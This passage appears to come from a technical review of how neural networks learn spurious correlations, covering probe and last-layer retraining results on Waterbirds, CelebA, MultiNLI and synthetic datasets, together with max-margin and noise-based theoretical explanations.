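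CelebA also gives the best evidence from photographs that ERM itself can learn the core feature. A ResNet-50 trained on CelebA from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of only 39.8% but a probe accuracy of 85.0%. The reweighting set has 728 photographs, and training a whole network from scratch on the balanced validation data gave 77.8%. The biased training set therefore contributed something that the balanced photographs could not. But large-scale pretraining makes even CelebA less informative, because a ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 88.3% with no training on CelebA, the same as Kirichenko and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50.

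FMOW is useful because its satellite images look so different from ImageNet photographs that a network cannot rely on transferred features alone. Training on FMOW improved probe accuracy for every network tested, and a ResNet-50 with random initial weights was not competitive. But FMOW tests a different kind of failure from Waterbirds, because its groups are regions of the world rather than pairings of a label with a misleading attribute. Balancing these groups gives rare regions more weight but does not require the probe to ignore the region.

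Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the synthetic datasets Dominoes and ColorMNIST from random weights, so pretraining can't explain the networks' high probe accuracy at correlations of 95%. This makes the result better evidence about ERM than a higher score on Waterbirds, although the synthetic images are much simpler.

### Supervised and self-supervised training

Izmailov and colleagues compared types of pretraining on a single architecture, ResNet-50. They pretrained it on ImageNet-1k either with labels or with one of three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, Barlow Twins or DINO). After fine-tuning and DFR, supervised pretraining gave the best results overall, but the self-supervised methods were close behind, so labels are not essential to good pretraining.

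Self-supervised learning has a much larger advantage when a network trains on the biased data from the start. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, used images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane. The digit always matched the vehicle in the training images, but they also made a second set with random pairings. They trained convolutional networks on the matched images with labels, with self-supervised methods, or as autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input from a compressed representation. They then froze each network and fitted two separate final layers to classify the vehicle, one on matched images and one on randomly paired images.

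| Training of the feature extractor | Matched test images, layer fitted to matched images | Random pairs, layer fitted to matched images | Random pairs, layer fitted to random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

The last column gives published average accuracies, and the first two are calculated from the published differences. The self-supervised row is an average over three methods, and the autoencoder row is an average over four.

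Shi and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy from matched to random pairs into two parts. The part that a new last layer recovers is the "linear head bias", and the rest is the "shift sensitivity". Accuracy fell by 48 to 50 points for each type of training, and a new last layer recovered nearly 35 of those points in the self-supervised networks but less than one in the supervised network.

Fitting the last layer to biased data makes the three types of network indistinguishable, because each classifier relies on the digit. Only the probe shows that the self-supervised networks and autoencoders encode the vehicle and that the supervised network has almost no linearly decodable information about it. The supervised result agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues, who found low probe accuracy for cars and trucks on Dominoes when the correlation was perfect.

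Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. A supervised network can reach zero training loss using the digit alone, but a network that has to reconstruct an image, or match altered copies of it, also benefits from encoding the vehicle. They found the same advantage on versions of FMOW and Camelyon17 in which they had made the label correlate strongly with the source of the image.

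These results are compatible with those of Izmailov and colleagues because the supervised networks trained on different labels. Telling ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart requires many kinds of features, and no single shortcut predicts every class. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the network only had to tell 0 from 1. Self-supervision seems to help most when a network needs few features to predict the labels.

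### Vision-language models and DINOv2

Studies in this literature usually use networks that are now old. Park and colleagues still used pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT in 2025, while many practitioners use larger pretrained models as frozen feature extractors. Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2 have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. They can classify an image without further training by comparing its vector with those of text prompts that describe the classes.

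Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested both models on Waterbirds and on a gender classification task. For the gender task, they placed people cut out of photographs on stereotyped backgrounds, with women in kitchens and men on construction sites. In the results below, the training correlation was 95% and all figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Classifier | Waterbirds: CLIP | Waterbirds: SigLIP 2 | Gender: CLIP | Gender: SigLIP 2 |
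|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 51.3% | 50.9% | 48.3% | 64.2% |
| Linear classifier fitted to biased images | 61.6% | 67.4% | 23.4% | 32.3% |
| DFR | 91.3% | 92.2% | 66.8% | 71.4% |

The results on Waterbirds resemble those of a ResNet-50. A linear classifier fitted to the biased training set relies heavily on the background, and DFR improves worst-group accuracy by 25 to 30 points. Pretraining on large collections of captioned images evidently does not stop a new classifier from learning the spurious correlation. *HSFM* (2026) supports this, since its method for correcting a classifier's hardest errors also improved worst-group accuracy on CLIP's image encoder, on Waterbirds and on a version of CelebA with a stronger correlation.

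DFR was less successful on the gender task, where average accuracy was also only about 75%. Zaazou and Thomas got better results by training the encoder further on composite images. Their method encourages the encoder to give an object the same vector on any background. A linear classifier fitted to biased images then reached 75.7% worst-group accuracy with CLIP and 75.8% with SigLIP 2. Since this classifier had no balanced training data, its accuracy is a conservative measure of the new features. The improvement over DFR suggests that gender was less clear in the original encoders' features than it could have been.

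The same method reached 92.1% and 93.2% on Waterbirds, about one point above DFR. Its composites used birds and scenes from the same two image collections used to build Waterbirds, so the choice of training data may again favour this benchmark. That choice cannot explain the whole result, because a comparison network trained on the same composites with class labels reached only 82.7% with CLIP and 88.3% with SigLIP 2.

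Zaazou and Thomas also measured how separately an encoder represents an object and its background. Let v_a be the vector for the object alone, v_b the vector for the background alone and v_ab the vector for the two combined. Their score is the cosine of the angle between the combined vector and the sum of the others:

S = v_ab · (v_a + v_b) / (‖v_ab‖ ‖v_a + v_b‖)

A score of 1 means that the combined vector points in the same direction as the sum. Among the smaller vision transformers, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for networks pretrained with ImageNet labels. DINOv2, a self-supervised successor to DINO, had the lowest score, 0.66.

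A high score makes it plausible that a linear classifier could remove the background's contribution, as in the toy network with output (y, a). But the score does not measure how well a probe can identify the object. DINOv2 might represent birds clearly but combine them with backgrounds less additively. CLIP's score may also be high partly because its vectors for natural images all lie within a narrow range of directions, as Zaazou and Thomas note. Vectors that share a large common component have a high cosine with one another whatever the images show. The evidence on DINO-type models is therefore less direct than the DFR results for CLIP and SigLIP 2.

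### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The published results allow a rough comparison of how much each choice changes probe accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ERM to the best balanced method | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| From ResNet-50 or BERT-Base to the best network | +6.1 | +2.8 | +9.0 | +11.0 |
| From random initial weights to pretraining | +39.0 | +3.3 | – | +28.4 |
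| From pretraining alone to pretraining and fine-tuning | +4.2 | +15.2 | – | +36.4 |

The first two rows and the entire MultiNLI column come from Izmailov and colleagues. The other figures in the last two rows come from Kirichenko and colleagues. The best networks are ConvNeXt Large on Waterbirds and CelebA, ConvNeXt Small on FMOW and DeBERTa-Large on MultiNLI.

On three of the four datasets, using a better network improves the probe result much more than balanced training does. On CelebA, the difference between the two is only about one point, which is too small to support a general ranking. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the gain from a better network, because the best network was chosen from up to 78 and the best balanced method from only a handful.

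The second row does not isolate the effect of architecture, because ConvNeXt Large differs from ResNet-50 in design, size and pretraining data. The pretraining schedule also matters. ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k, but 94.3% in the comparison that used ImageNet-22k pretraining. This 2.9-point difference is larger than any gain from balanced training in the table.

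The effect of model size is equally hard to isolate in vision-language models. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports that, with the same 80 prompt templates, overall accuracy on a version of Waterbirds was 84.3% for OpenAI's CLIP B/32 and 95.1% for the larger L/14. L/14 also divides images into smaller patches, which could help it recognize small birds. These results come from text prompts, so they do not show how much a probe would gain from the larger model.

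The effect of pretraining also depends on the size of the benchmark. With the same architecture and ImageNet weights, pretraining has a 39-point effect on Waterbirds and a three-point effect on the larger CelebA. With enough training images, a network can learn much of what pretraining would otherwise provide.

Comparisons between papers are also difficult because feature preprocessing can matter as much as the network that produced the features. Holstege and colleagues whitened the representation of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, more than twice the gain from replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt Large under DFR.

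## Why does the last layer give the core feature too little weight?

The last layer probably gives the core feature too little weight because the spurious feature can fit most of the training data with smaller weights. The few minority examples do little to prevent this, since the last layer can fit each one through details unique to it. This explanation comes from the theory of linear classifiers on a fixed representation, and it accounts for several of the results above, but not all of them.

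In the toy network that outputs (y, a), the weights (1, 0) classify every training example correctly and (1, 2) do not, so it is hard to see why ERM would learn (1, 2). But a real representation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and many weight vectors can classify the whole training set correctly. Some rely on the bird and others on the background, and the training labels alone don't determine which one ERM learns.

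### The max-margin classifier

For an example with representation x and label y = ±1, the margin under weights w is y(w · x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^−margin), falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once every margin is positive, doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and only their direction converges.

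The examples with the smallest margins determine that direction. An example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the loss of one with a margin of 10, so further training mainly raises the smallest margins. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the solution of

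minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The max-margin solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The direction of the weights converges much more slowly than the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the weights while their direction slowly rotates towards this solution.

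A last layer that trains together with the rest of a network does not meet these conditions exactly. Soudry and colleagues extended their proof to a layer of a deep network only in a restricted setting. *Position* (2026) cites Lyu and Li (2020), who later extended the result to a class of deep networks and found that margins in small image networks kept growing after training error reached zero. The max-margin classifier is therefore best treated as an approximation to the last layer that ERM learns.

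Researchers usually view this result favorably. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain why trained classifiers work on new data, since standard theory guarantees low error for classifiers with large margins. That guarantee covers average error on data like the training data, and on Waterbirds 95% of such data comes from the majority groups.

### A worked example

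Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) how the max-margin solution can favour a spurious feature. The example below illustrates their argument with invented data. Its two constants, 5 and 400, come from a simulation by Holstege and colleagues.

Suppose each example's representation is (y, 5a, n). The core feature y and the spurious attribute a are ±1 as before, so the spurious coordinate is five times as large as the core one. The noise vector n differs for every example and has squared length 400. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular when the space has many more dimensions than there are examples, so we assume the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular. There are m minority examples, with a = −y, and so many majority examples that fitting them using the noise would require a very long weight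 vector.

Let q be the share of the majority examples' margin that comes from the spurious feature. The squared length of the weight vector then has three parts:

1. The core feature has to supply a margin of 1 − q. Its coordinate is ±1, so its weight is 1 − q, which adds (1 − q)².
2. The spurious feature has to supply q. Its coordinate is ±5, so a weight of q/5 is enough, which adds q²/25 = 0.04q².
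3. For a minority example, the two features together give (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, which is 2q too little. Adding a multiple of the example's own noise vector to the weights makes up the difference. The multiple is 2q/400, which adds (2q/400)² × 400 = 0.01q² per minority example and does not change the score of any other example.

The total is

‖w‖² = (1 − q)² + q²(0.04 + 0.01m)

which is smallest at q = 1/(1.04 + 0.01m).

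A new minority example has its own noise vector, perpendicular to all those from training, so the third part of the weights adds nothing to its margin. The margin is therefore 1 − 2q, and the classifier gets the example wrong whenever q is above 0.5, that is, when m is below 96.

| Minority examples | ‖w‖² with the core feature only (q = 0) | ‖w‖² with the spurious feature only (q = 1) | Best q | ‖w‖² at the best q | Margin of a new minority example |
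|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.61 |
| 96 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 5.04 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In every row, the classifier gets all of its training examples right with a margin of at least 1. With 20 minority examples in training, it misclassifies every new minority example, and with 500 it classifies them all correctly. The classifier can memorize a training example by fitting its noise, and this takes much less weight for 20 examples than for 500.

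With 20 minority examples, the last layer gives the core coordinate a weight of 0.19 and the spurious coordinate a weight of 0.16. The spurious feature has the smaller weight but contributes four times as much to the score, because its coordinate is five times as large. "Too little weight" therefore refers to a feature's contribution to the score, and comparing the raw weights can be misleading.

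The core feature is outweighed, but its share never falls to zero. With no minority examples, q is 0.96 and the core feature still supplies 4% of the margin. Setting the spurious coordinate to zero then gives the score the right sign for every bird. This matches the result for the Waterbirds network trained without minority images, which still classified 94% of its worse group correctly once the background was grey.

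For a spurious feature of scale γ and noise vectors of squared length L, the classifier fails on new minority examples when

m < (L/4)(1 − 1/γ²)

If both features have the same scale, the right-hand side is zero and the failure disappears. A larger L makes memorization easier, so preventing the failure requires more minority examples.

### A spurious feature that is less noisy

The last layer can also favor a spurious feature that is no larger than the core feature. In the theory of Sagawa and colleagues (2020), both features have the same scale, but the core feature predicts the label less reliably than the spurious feature predicts the spurious attribute. For example, some birds are hard to identify, while nearly every lake is easy to recognize. A classifier that relies on the background then has to memorize only the minority examples, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize the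 hard birds in every group. In a large dataset, these hard birds can easily outnumber the minority examples.

They proved two bounds on the length of the weights, given enough noise coordinates. Some classifier that ignores the core feature fits all the training data with

‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min / σ²

where n_min is the number of minority examples and σ² is the typical squared length of a noise vector. Every classifier that ignores the spurious feature and fits the data has

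‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · n / σ²

where n is the number of all training examples and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants. When n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the shortest weights are those that use the spurious feature.

Sagawa and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which the max-margin classifier is wrong on at least two thirds of new examples in its worst group. Without noise coordinates, a classifier trained with equal weight on each group can keep its worst-group error below one quarter. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, a much higher ratio than in any of the benchmarks. However, in a simulation with a ratio of nine to one, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large models no longer did worse than small ones when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with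 noise.

One of their experiments on Waterbirds tested the classifier separately from the feature extractor. They froze a pretrained ResNet-18, passed its output through up to 10,000 random nonlinear projections, and fitted only a logistic regression, again weighting each group equally. With 90 projections, worst-group error was 26.6% on test images and 17.7% on training images. With enough projections to bring training error to zero, worst-group test error was at least 42.4%. The ResNet-18 was the same throughout, so the error cannot have risen because the extractor lost information about the bird. The larger classifiers had more ways to memorize the minority images.

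### Why reweighting fails where subsampling works

The max-margin problem requires every training example to have a margin of at least 1, regardless of its weight in the loss. Giving the minority groups more weight therefore changes how training proceeds but not the classifier it converges to, as long as the classifier can fit all the data.

Removing majority examples does change the end point, because it removes constraints. If the worked example had equal numbers of majority and minority examples, the earlier symmetry argument for DFR would apply, and the best weight on the spurious feature would be zero.

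Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Among the networks trained on all the data with a reweighted loss, the smallest had the lowest worst-group error, 25.6%, while large networks exceeded 60%. Average error was about 11% for both the large network trained on the subset and the smallest network trained on all the data.

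Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar difference when they refitted only the last layer. Using held-out CelebA data, they either sampled all groups equally often from the full set or cut the set down to groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy was 67.7% with balanced sampling and 88.3% with equal-sized groups. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of cutting the set down, because the second figure comes from full DFR, which also uses an L1 penalty and averages ten fits.

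The same reasoning may explain why early stopping matters so much for balanced training. If reweighting affects only the path training takes, not the solution it reaches, its benefit should appear partway through and then fade. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy under group reweighting was about ten points higher partway through training than at the end.

Weight decay can also prevent memorization. In the worked example, memorizing each data point lengthens the weight vector, so a strong enough penalty on length leaves some minority examples misclassified during training. If the loss upweights those examples, they keep pushing the last layer towards the core feature. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error of large models trained with a reweighted loss. Under plain ERM, the push is much weaker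 because minority examples make up so little of the loss.

### Variance and whitening

Features in a real representation do not occupy one coordinate each, so their scale is harder to define. Holstege and colleagues measure it through the covariance matrix of the representation. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the data along direction k. Let v_k be the weight on direction k after rescaling that direction to have variance one. The squared length of the original weights is then

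‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

Relying on a direction with a variance of 25 therefore adds only 1/25 as much to the squared length as relying equally on a direction with a variance of 1. This is the factor of 0.04 in the worked example, ignoring the correlation between the two features. An L2 penalty of fixed strength contains the same sum, so the tendency towards high-variance directions does not require training to convergence.

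Whitening rescales the representation so that every direction has variance one. The quantity to minimize becomes Σ v_k², so a direction's variance no longer gives it an advantage. For centred data, this sum is proportional to the sum of the squared margins, and a classifier that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1 is therefore optimal. In the worked example, a classifier can do this using only the core feature, but not using only the spurious feature, which gives majority and minority examples margins of opposite sign.

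Holstege and colleagues proved that whitening largely removes the spurious feature's advantage in a version of this example with slightly noisy features. Their simulation had 1,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. For those settings, their formula for very large datasets implies that the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a majority example's margin and the spurious feature about 0.02, whatever the spurious feature's scale. In the simulation, worst-group accuracy after whitening was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more noise coordinates, it was lower but still well above that of ordinary logistic regression.

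They then fitted ordinary linear classifiers, balanced by class but not by group, to the representations of fine-tuned networks. Whitening produced the 13.5-point gain on Waterbirds mentioned earlier and significantly improved results on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Before whitening, the classifiers relied mostly on the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and afterwards on directions with much smaller ones. The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the geometry of the representation contributes to the failure, because whitening adds no information about groups.

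Standardization's result on Waterbirds does not fit this explanation. Standardization also reduced reliance on high-variance directions, though by less than whitening did, so it should have given a smaller improvement. Instead, whitening beat it by 23.6 points, so standardization must have been about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Something other than variance evidently affects how much these classifiers rely on the background.

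### Why "simple" need not mean "spurious"

Holstege and colleagues call a feature simple when it lies along high-variance directions, and they acknowledge that their method relies on the assumption that simple features are spurious. Mathematically, the core feature could be the simple one instead. If the core feature in the worked example had scale 5 and the spurious feature scale 1, then with 20 minority examples the spurious feature would supply only 3% of the margin. The tendency towards high-variance directions would then protect the minority groups, and whitening would remove that protection.

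On MultiNLI, whitening also made the classifier rely on lower-variance directions, but it did not improve worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature.

In the reversed Waterbirds task, where the network has to classify the background, the bird misled the network about as badly as the background misled one that classified birds. If backgrounds always had a larger scale than birds, a network that classifies backgrounds should be hard to mislead. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each task, so the scale of each feature could have changed during training. An account that starts from a fixed representation cannot explain this, because a feature's variance in a trained network is partly a result of how the network learned it.

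### Refitting on training data and on held-out data

The worked example treats the noise vectors as given, but in a trained network they depend on what the extractor has learned. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 coordinates, far too few for a linear classifier to tell CelebA's 162,770 training photographs apart by random noise. If the last layer fits the photographs of blond men individually, the extractor must have learned directions that identify those photographs but would not identify new photographs of blond men.

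This would explain why DFR works less well when its reweighting set comes from the training data. The extractor has already learned to separate the minority examples in that set, so the new last layer can fit them without relying on the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two sources of data on all four benchmarks. All figures are worst-group accuracies. The last column repeats the earlier results for extractors trained without minority groups.

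| Dataset | ERM, own last layer | Refitted on training data | Refitted on held-out data | Extractor trained without minority groups, refitted on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.5% |

Held-out data gave better results than training data on all four datasets, and the largest gap was 12 points, on CivilComments. On three of the datasets, the training set has more minority examples than the held-out set, so the amount of data can't explain the gap. CelebA, for example, has 1,387 training photographs of blond men and 182 held-out ones. On Waterbirds, the smallest group has 133 held-out images and 56 training images, which could explain the gap of under three points.

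The last column is the more direct test of memorization, because an extractor that never trained on the minority examples cannot have memorized them. Worst-group accuracy was more than 8 points higher than with the ordinary extractor on both CelebA and CivilComments, and 1.5 points higher on MultiNLI, even though this extractor had less data to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues write that this variant did better on every dataset, but in their results it was 0.3 points worse on Waterbirds.

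In a two-dimensional plot of the Waterbirds representations, minority images that the extractor had trained on were visibly different from new images in the same groups. The two sets overlapped when the extractor had not trained on the minority images. Accuracy on Waterbirds was almost the same in both cases, so a visible shift of this kind does not necessarily harm the new last layer.

The data used to refit the last layer can change the conclusion about what a network encodes. On CivilComments, refitting on held-out comments improved worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, while refitting on training data with the same frozen representation improved it by only 2.4. The smaller improvement alone would suggest that the representation contains little useful information that the original last layer doesn't already use.

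## When is the core feature missing from the representation?

The core feature is most likely to be missing when the spurious feature predicts the training label almost perfectly and is much easier to learn or less noisy. In milder cases, training tends to weaken the core feature without removing it, and how much remains depends on the amount of data and the length of training. Much of the evidence comes from proofs about two-layer networks. Most of these proofs track the network's output or weights and do not involve a probe, so they are better evidence of when learning slows down than of what a probe could still decode.

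### Features that networks ignore or suppress

Shah and colleagues (2020) made the strongest case that networks can fail to learn a core feature. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight segments could separate the classes using that feature alone. They then trained networks on data in which a simple and a complex feature both predicted the label perfectly. In their image experiment, which later work adapted as Dominoes, a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Randomizing the digits in the test images reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing, while randomizing the vehicles had almost no effect. They called this reliance on the simpler feature extreme simplicity bias, but without a probe they could not tell whether the representation still contained the vehicle.

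In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used probes to decode features such as shape, texture and colour from networks before and after training. Their synthetic datasets let them control how well each feature predicted the label. When two features predicted the label equally well, training favoured one of them, usually the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. Training also partly suppressed features that were irrelevant to the task. In some cases, an easy but weakly predictive feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

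Both sets of results are consistent with the findings of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose own probe on Dominoes also failed when the correlation was perfect and the gap in difficulty was large. Hermann and Lampinen's last result suggests that a large gap in difficulty can weaken the representation of the core feature somewhat even when the correlation is imperfect.

### When the core feature is noisier than the spurious one

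A feature can also lose out because it predicts the training labels less reliably. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied this in a model where the label y is a number and the input has a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂. In the training data,

y = x₁β + ε_core

x₂ = yγᵀ + ε_spu

Here β and γ are fixed unit vectors. The core noise ε_core has variance η_core², and each coordinate of the spurious noise ε_spu has variance η_spu². In the test data, the spurious part is pure noise, x₂ = ε_spu.

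The network is linear, f(x) = xWb, where W is the feature extractor and b is the last layer. Ye and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and trained both layers to minimize squared error. They then froze W and refitted b on the test distribution. Because the label contains noise, the lowest possible test error is η_core²/2.

During training, the network does best by combining the two features. The core feature gets a share

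α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the spurious feature gets the rest. If the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one, its share is small. A refitted last layer then has to amplify it, which also amplifies the useless spurious part.

Two theorems describe the error after refitting:

- If η_core < η_spu, the error is at most (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time.
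- If η_core > η_spu, the error after unlimited training is at least (1 + κη_core²/(2η_spu²)) times the optimum. The factor κ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the trained weights, the spread of the core features and the spurious noise.

With a core noise of 0.1 and a spurious noise of 0.5, the first theorem guarantees an error within 4% of the optimum. If the two values are swapped, the second theorem's lower bound on the error is 13.5 times the optimum when κ = 1, but much weaker when κ is small. The squared noise ratio therefore gives only the scale of the possible increase in error.

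The trade-off is easiest to see if the extractor passes on just one number, the weighted sum of the core and spurious features. Refitting can then only rescale that number. If the core signal x₁β has variance 1, the model gives these errors:

| Core noise | Spurious noise | Core share α | Lowest possible error | Error after refitting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.005 | 0.0052 | 1.04 |
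| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.556 | 4.4 |

In the last row, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.625, so refitting recovers very little of the core feature. A real representation has many coordinates, which gives a probe more ways to separate the two features than in this example.

The theorems help explain why DFR does so well on Waterbirds. Ye and colleagues put the core noise at 0%, because the labels come from the bird, and the spurious noise at 5%, because the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training images. The benchmark is therefore built so that the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, which is the favourable case in the theory. In a dataset where people often mislabel the birds, the same method could leave much weaker features.

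### Experiments with wrong labels

Ye and colleagues tested this by adding label errors to Dominoes, Waterbirds and CelebA. The errors were in the data used to train the network and refit the last layer, but not in the test data. They compared the probe accuracy of ImageNet-pretrained networks before and after ERM training. They calculated worst-group accuracy over two groups, defined by the spurious attribute alone, so their results are not directly comparable with the four-group figures above.

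An experiment on Dominoes, with vehicles as the core feature, varied the noise in the core and spurious features from 0% to 20% each. ERM training improved probe accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one. As core noise rose or spurious noise fell, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss of 12 points. Reducing spurious noise alone also hurt accuracy, so wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, and the relative noise of the two features matters too.

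On the other two datasets, they varied only the core noise and kept the spurious noise at 5% for Waterbirds and 6% for CelebA. To get 6% on CelebA, they removed most of the women without blond hair. The table shows how much ERM training changed worst-group probe accuracy.

| Wrong labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.8 points | +2.5 points |
| 10% | −5.5 points | +0.5 points |

On Waterbirds, ERM training was already harmful at 6% core noise, just above the spurious noise. On CelebA, it still helped slightly at 10%, so equal noise levels do not mark a sharp threshold in practice.

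When 10% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, ERM training must have damaged the representation, because the wrong labels barely affected a probe fitted without that training. With the last layer fitted to features from the pretrained network, worst-group accuracy was 93.2% with correct labels and 93.1% with 10% wrong labels. With ERM features, it fell from 95.0% to 87.6%.

The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some pretrained features fixed and trains the rest with ERM. With 10% wrong labels, it reached 92.4% on Waterbirds. It also beat ERM by 2.3 to 2.8 points on three domain generalization datasets with no added noise, after both methods refitted the last layer on the new domain. This suggests that ERM can discard useful features even without deliberate label errors, though Freeze then Train also uses a network twice as large.

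Methods that emphasize misclassified examples did worse than ERM when many labels were wrong. One of them, Just Train Twice, fell from 93.3% to 78.6% on Waterbirds. It treats misclassified examples as likely members of minority groups, but here many were just mislabelled.

### How a spurious feature slows learning

Even with correct labels, a network that has already learned the spurious feature gets a weaker training signal for learning the core one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much weaker. If μ is the share of minority examples and the network predicts as well as the spurious feature alone allows, it gives the correct label a probability of 1 − μ on majority examples and μ on minority ones.

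Under the logistic loss, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This is μ for a majority example and 1 − μ for a minority one, so the average effect is

(1 − μ)μ + μ(1 − μ) = 2μ(1 − μ)

Without the spurious correlation, an untrained network would give each label a probability of one half, and the average effect would also be one half. The correlation therefore multiplies the gradient that drives learning of the core feature by 4μ(1 − μ). This factor is 19% at a minority share of 5%, and with no minority examples it approaches zero as the network grows more confident.

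LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, estimated how long the core feature takes to overtake the spurious one. They used an idealized model of a single neuron whose weight on the spurious feature has stopped growing. If its weight on the core feature starts at w₀, the time is

log(√g / w₀) / (2μ(1 − μ)g), where g = log((1 − μ)/μ)

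Time here means the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The next table applies both formulas, with w₀ = 0.01.

| Minority share | Core gradient, relative to no correlation | Time until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 13 |
| 5% | 19% | 18 |
| 1% | 4% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 404 |
| 0% | approaches 0 | never |

Going from 10% to 5% slows learning only slightly, but going from 1% to 0.1% makes it about seven times slower. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that learning time barely depended on the strength of the correlation until about 80% of examples followed it, and then increased sharply.

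The experiments used inputs made of +1s and −1s. In the simplest version, the core feature is the product of ten inputs and the spurious feature is the product of four others. A product of more inputs is harder to learn, so the researchers could set the difficulty of each feature separately. Simpler spurious features generally delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex slowed it. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious correlation was 99%.

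With limited data, the delay can lead to a lasting loss of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on two harder tasks and refitted the last layer on balanced data. One task had 60,000 examples, with labels that depended on whether a sum of the form x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … was negative. The other paired cats and dogs, the core feature, with cars and trucks. The accuracies below are averages over groups, converted from the published correlations between predictions and labels.

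| Task | Minority share | Original last layer | Refitted last layer | Network trained without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 10% | 78% | 81% | 88% |
| Cats and dogs | 5% | 69% | 78% | 85% |

Refitting closed less than a third of the gap on the first task and just over half on the second. A better probe might close more, but the results suggest that the core feature was only partly learned. On the original Dominoes at the same 95% correlation, Kirichenko and colleagues' probe almost matched a network trained without the spurious feature. The difference may arise because cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than cars and trucks and may need more training images. The rule that a core feature is decodable unless the correlation is perfect is therefore too optimistic for difficult core features.

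Pretraining makes the core feature less likely to be missing. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks relied little on the spurious feature in Dominoes, even when it was strongly correlated with the label. These networks already encode much of the core feature, so they do not have to learn it from a weak gradient.

### A proof for a two-layer network

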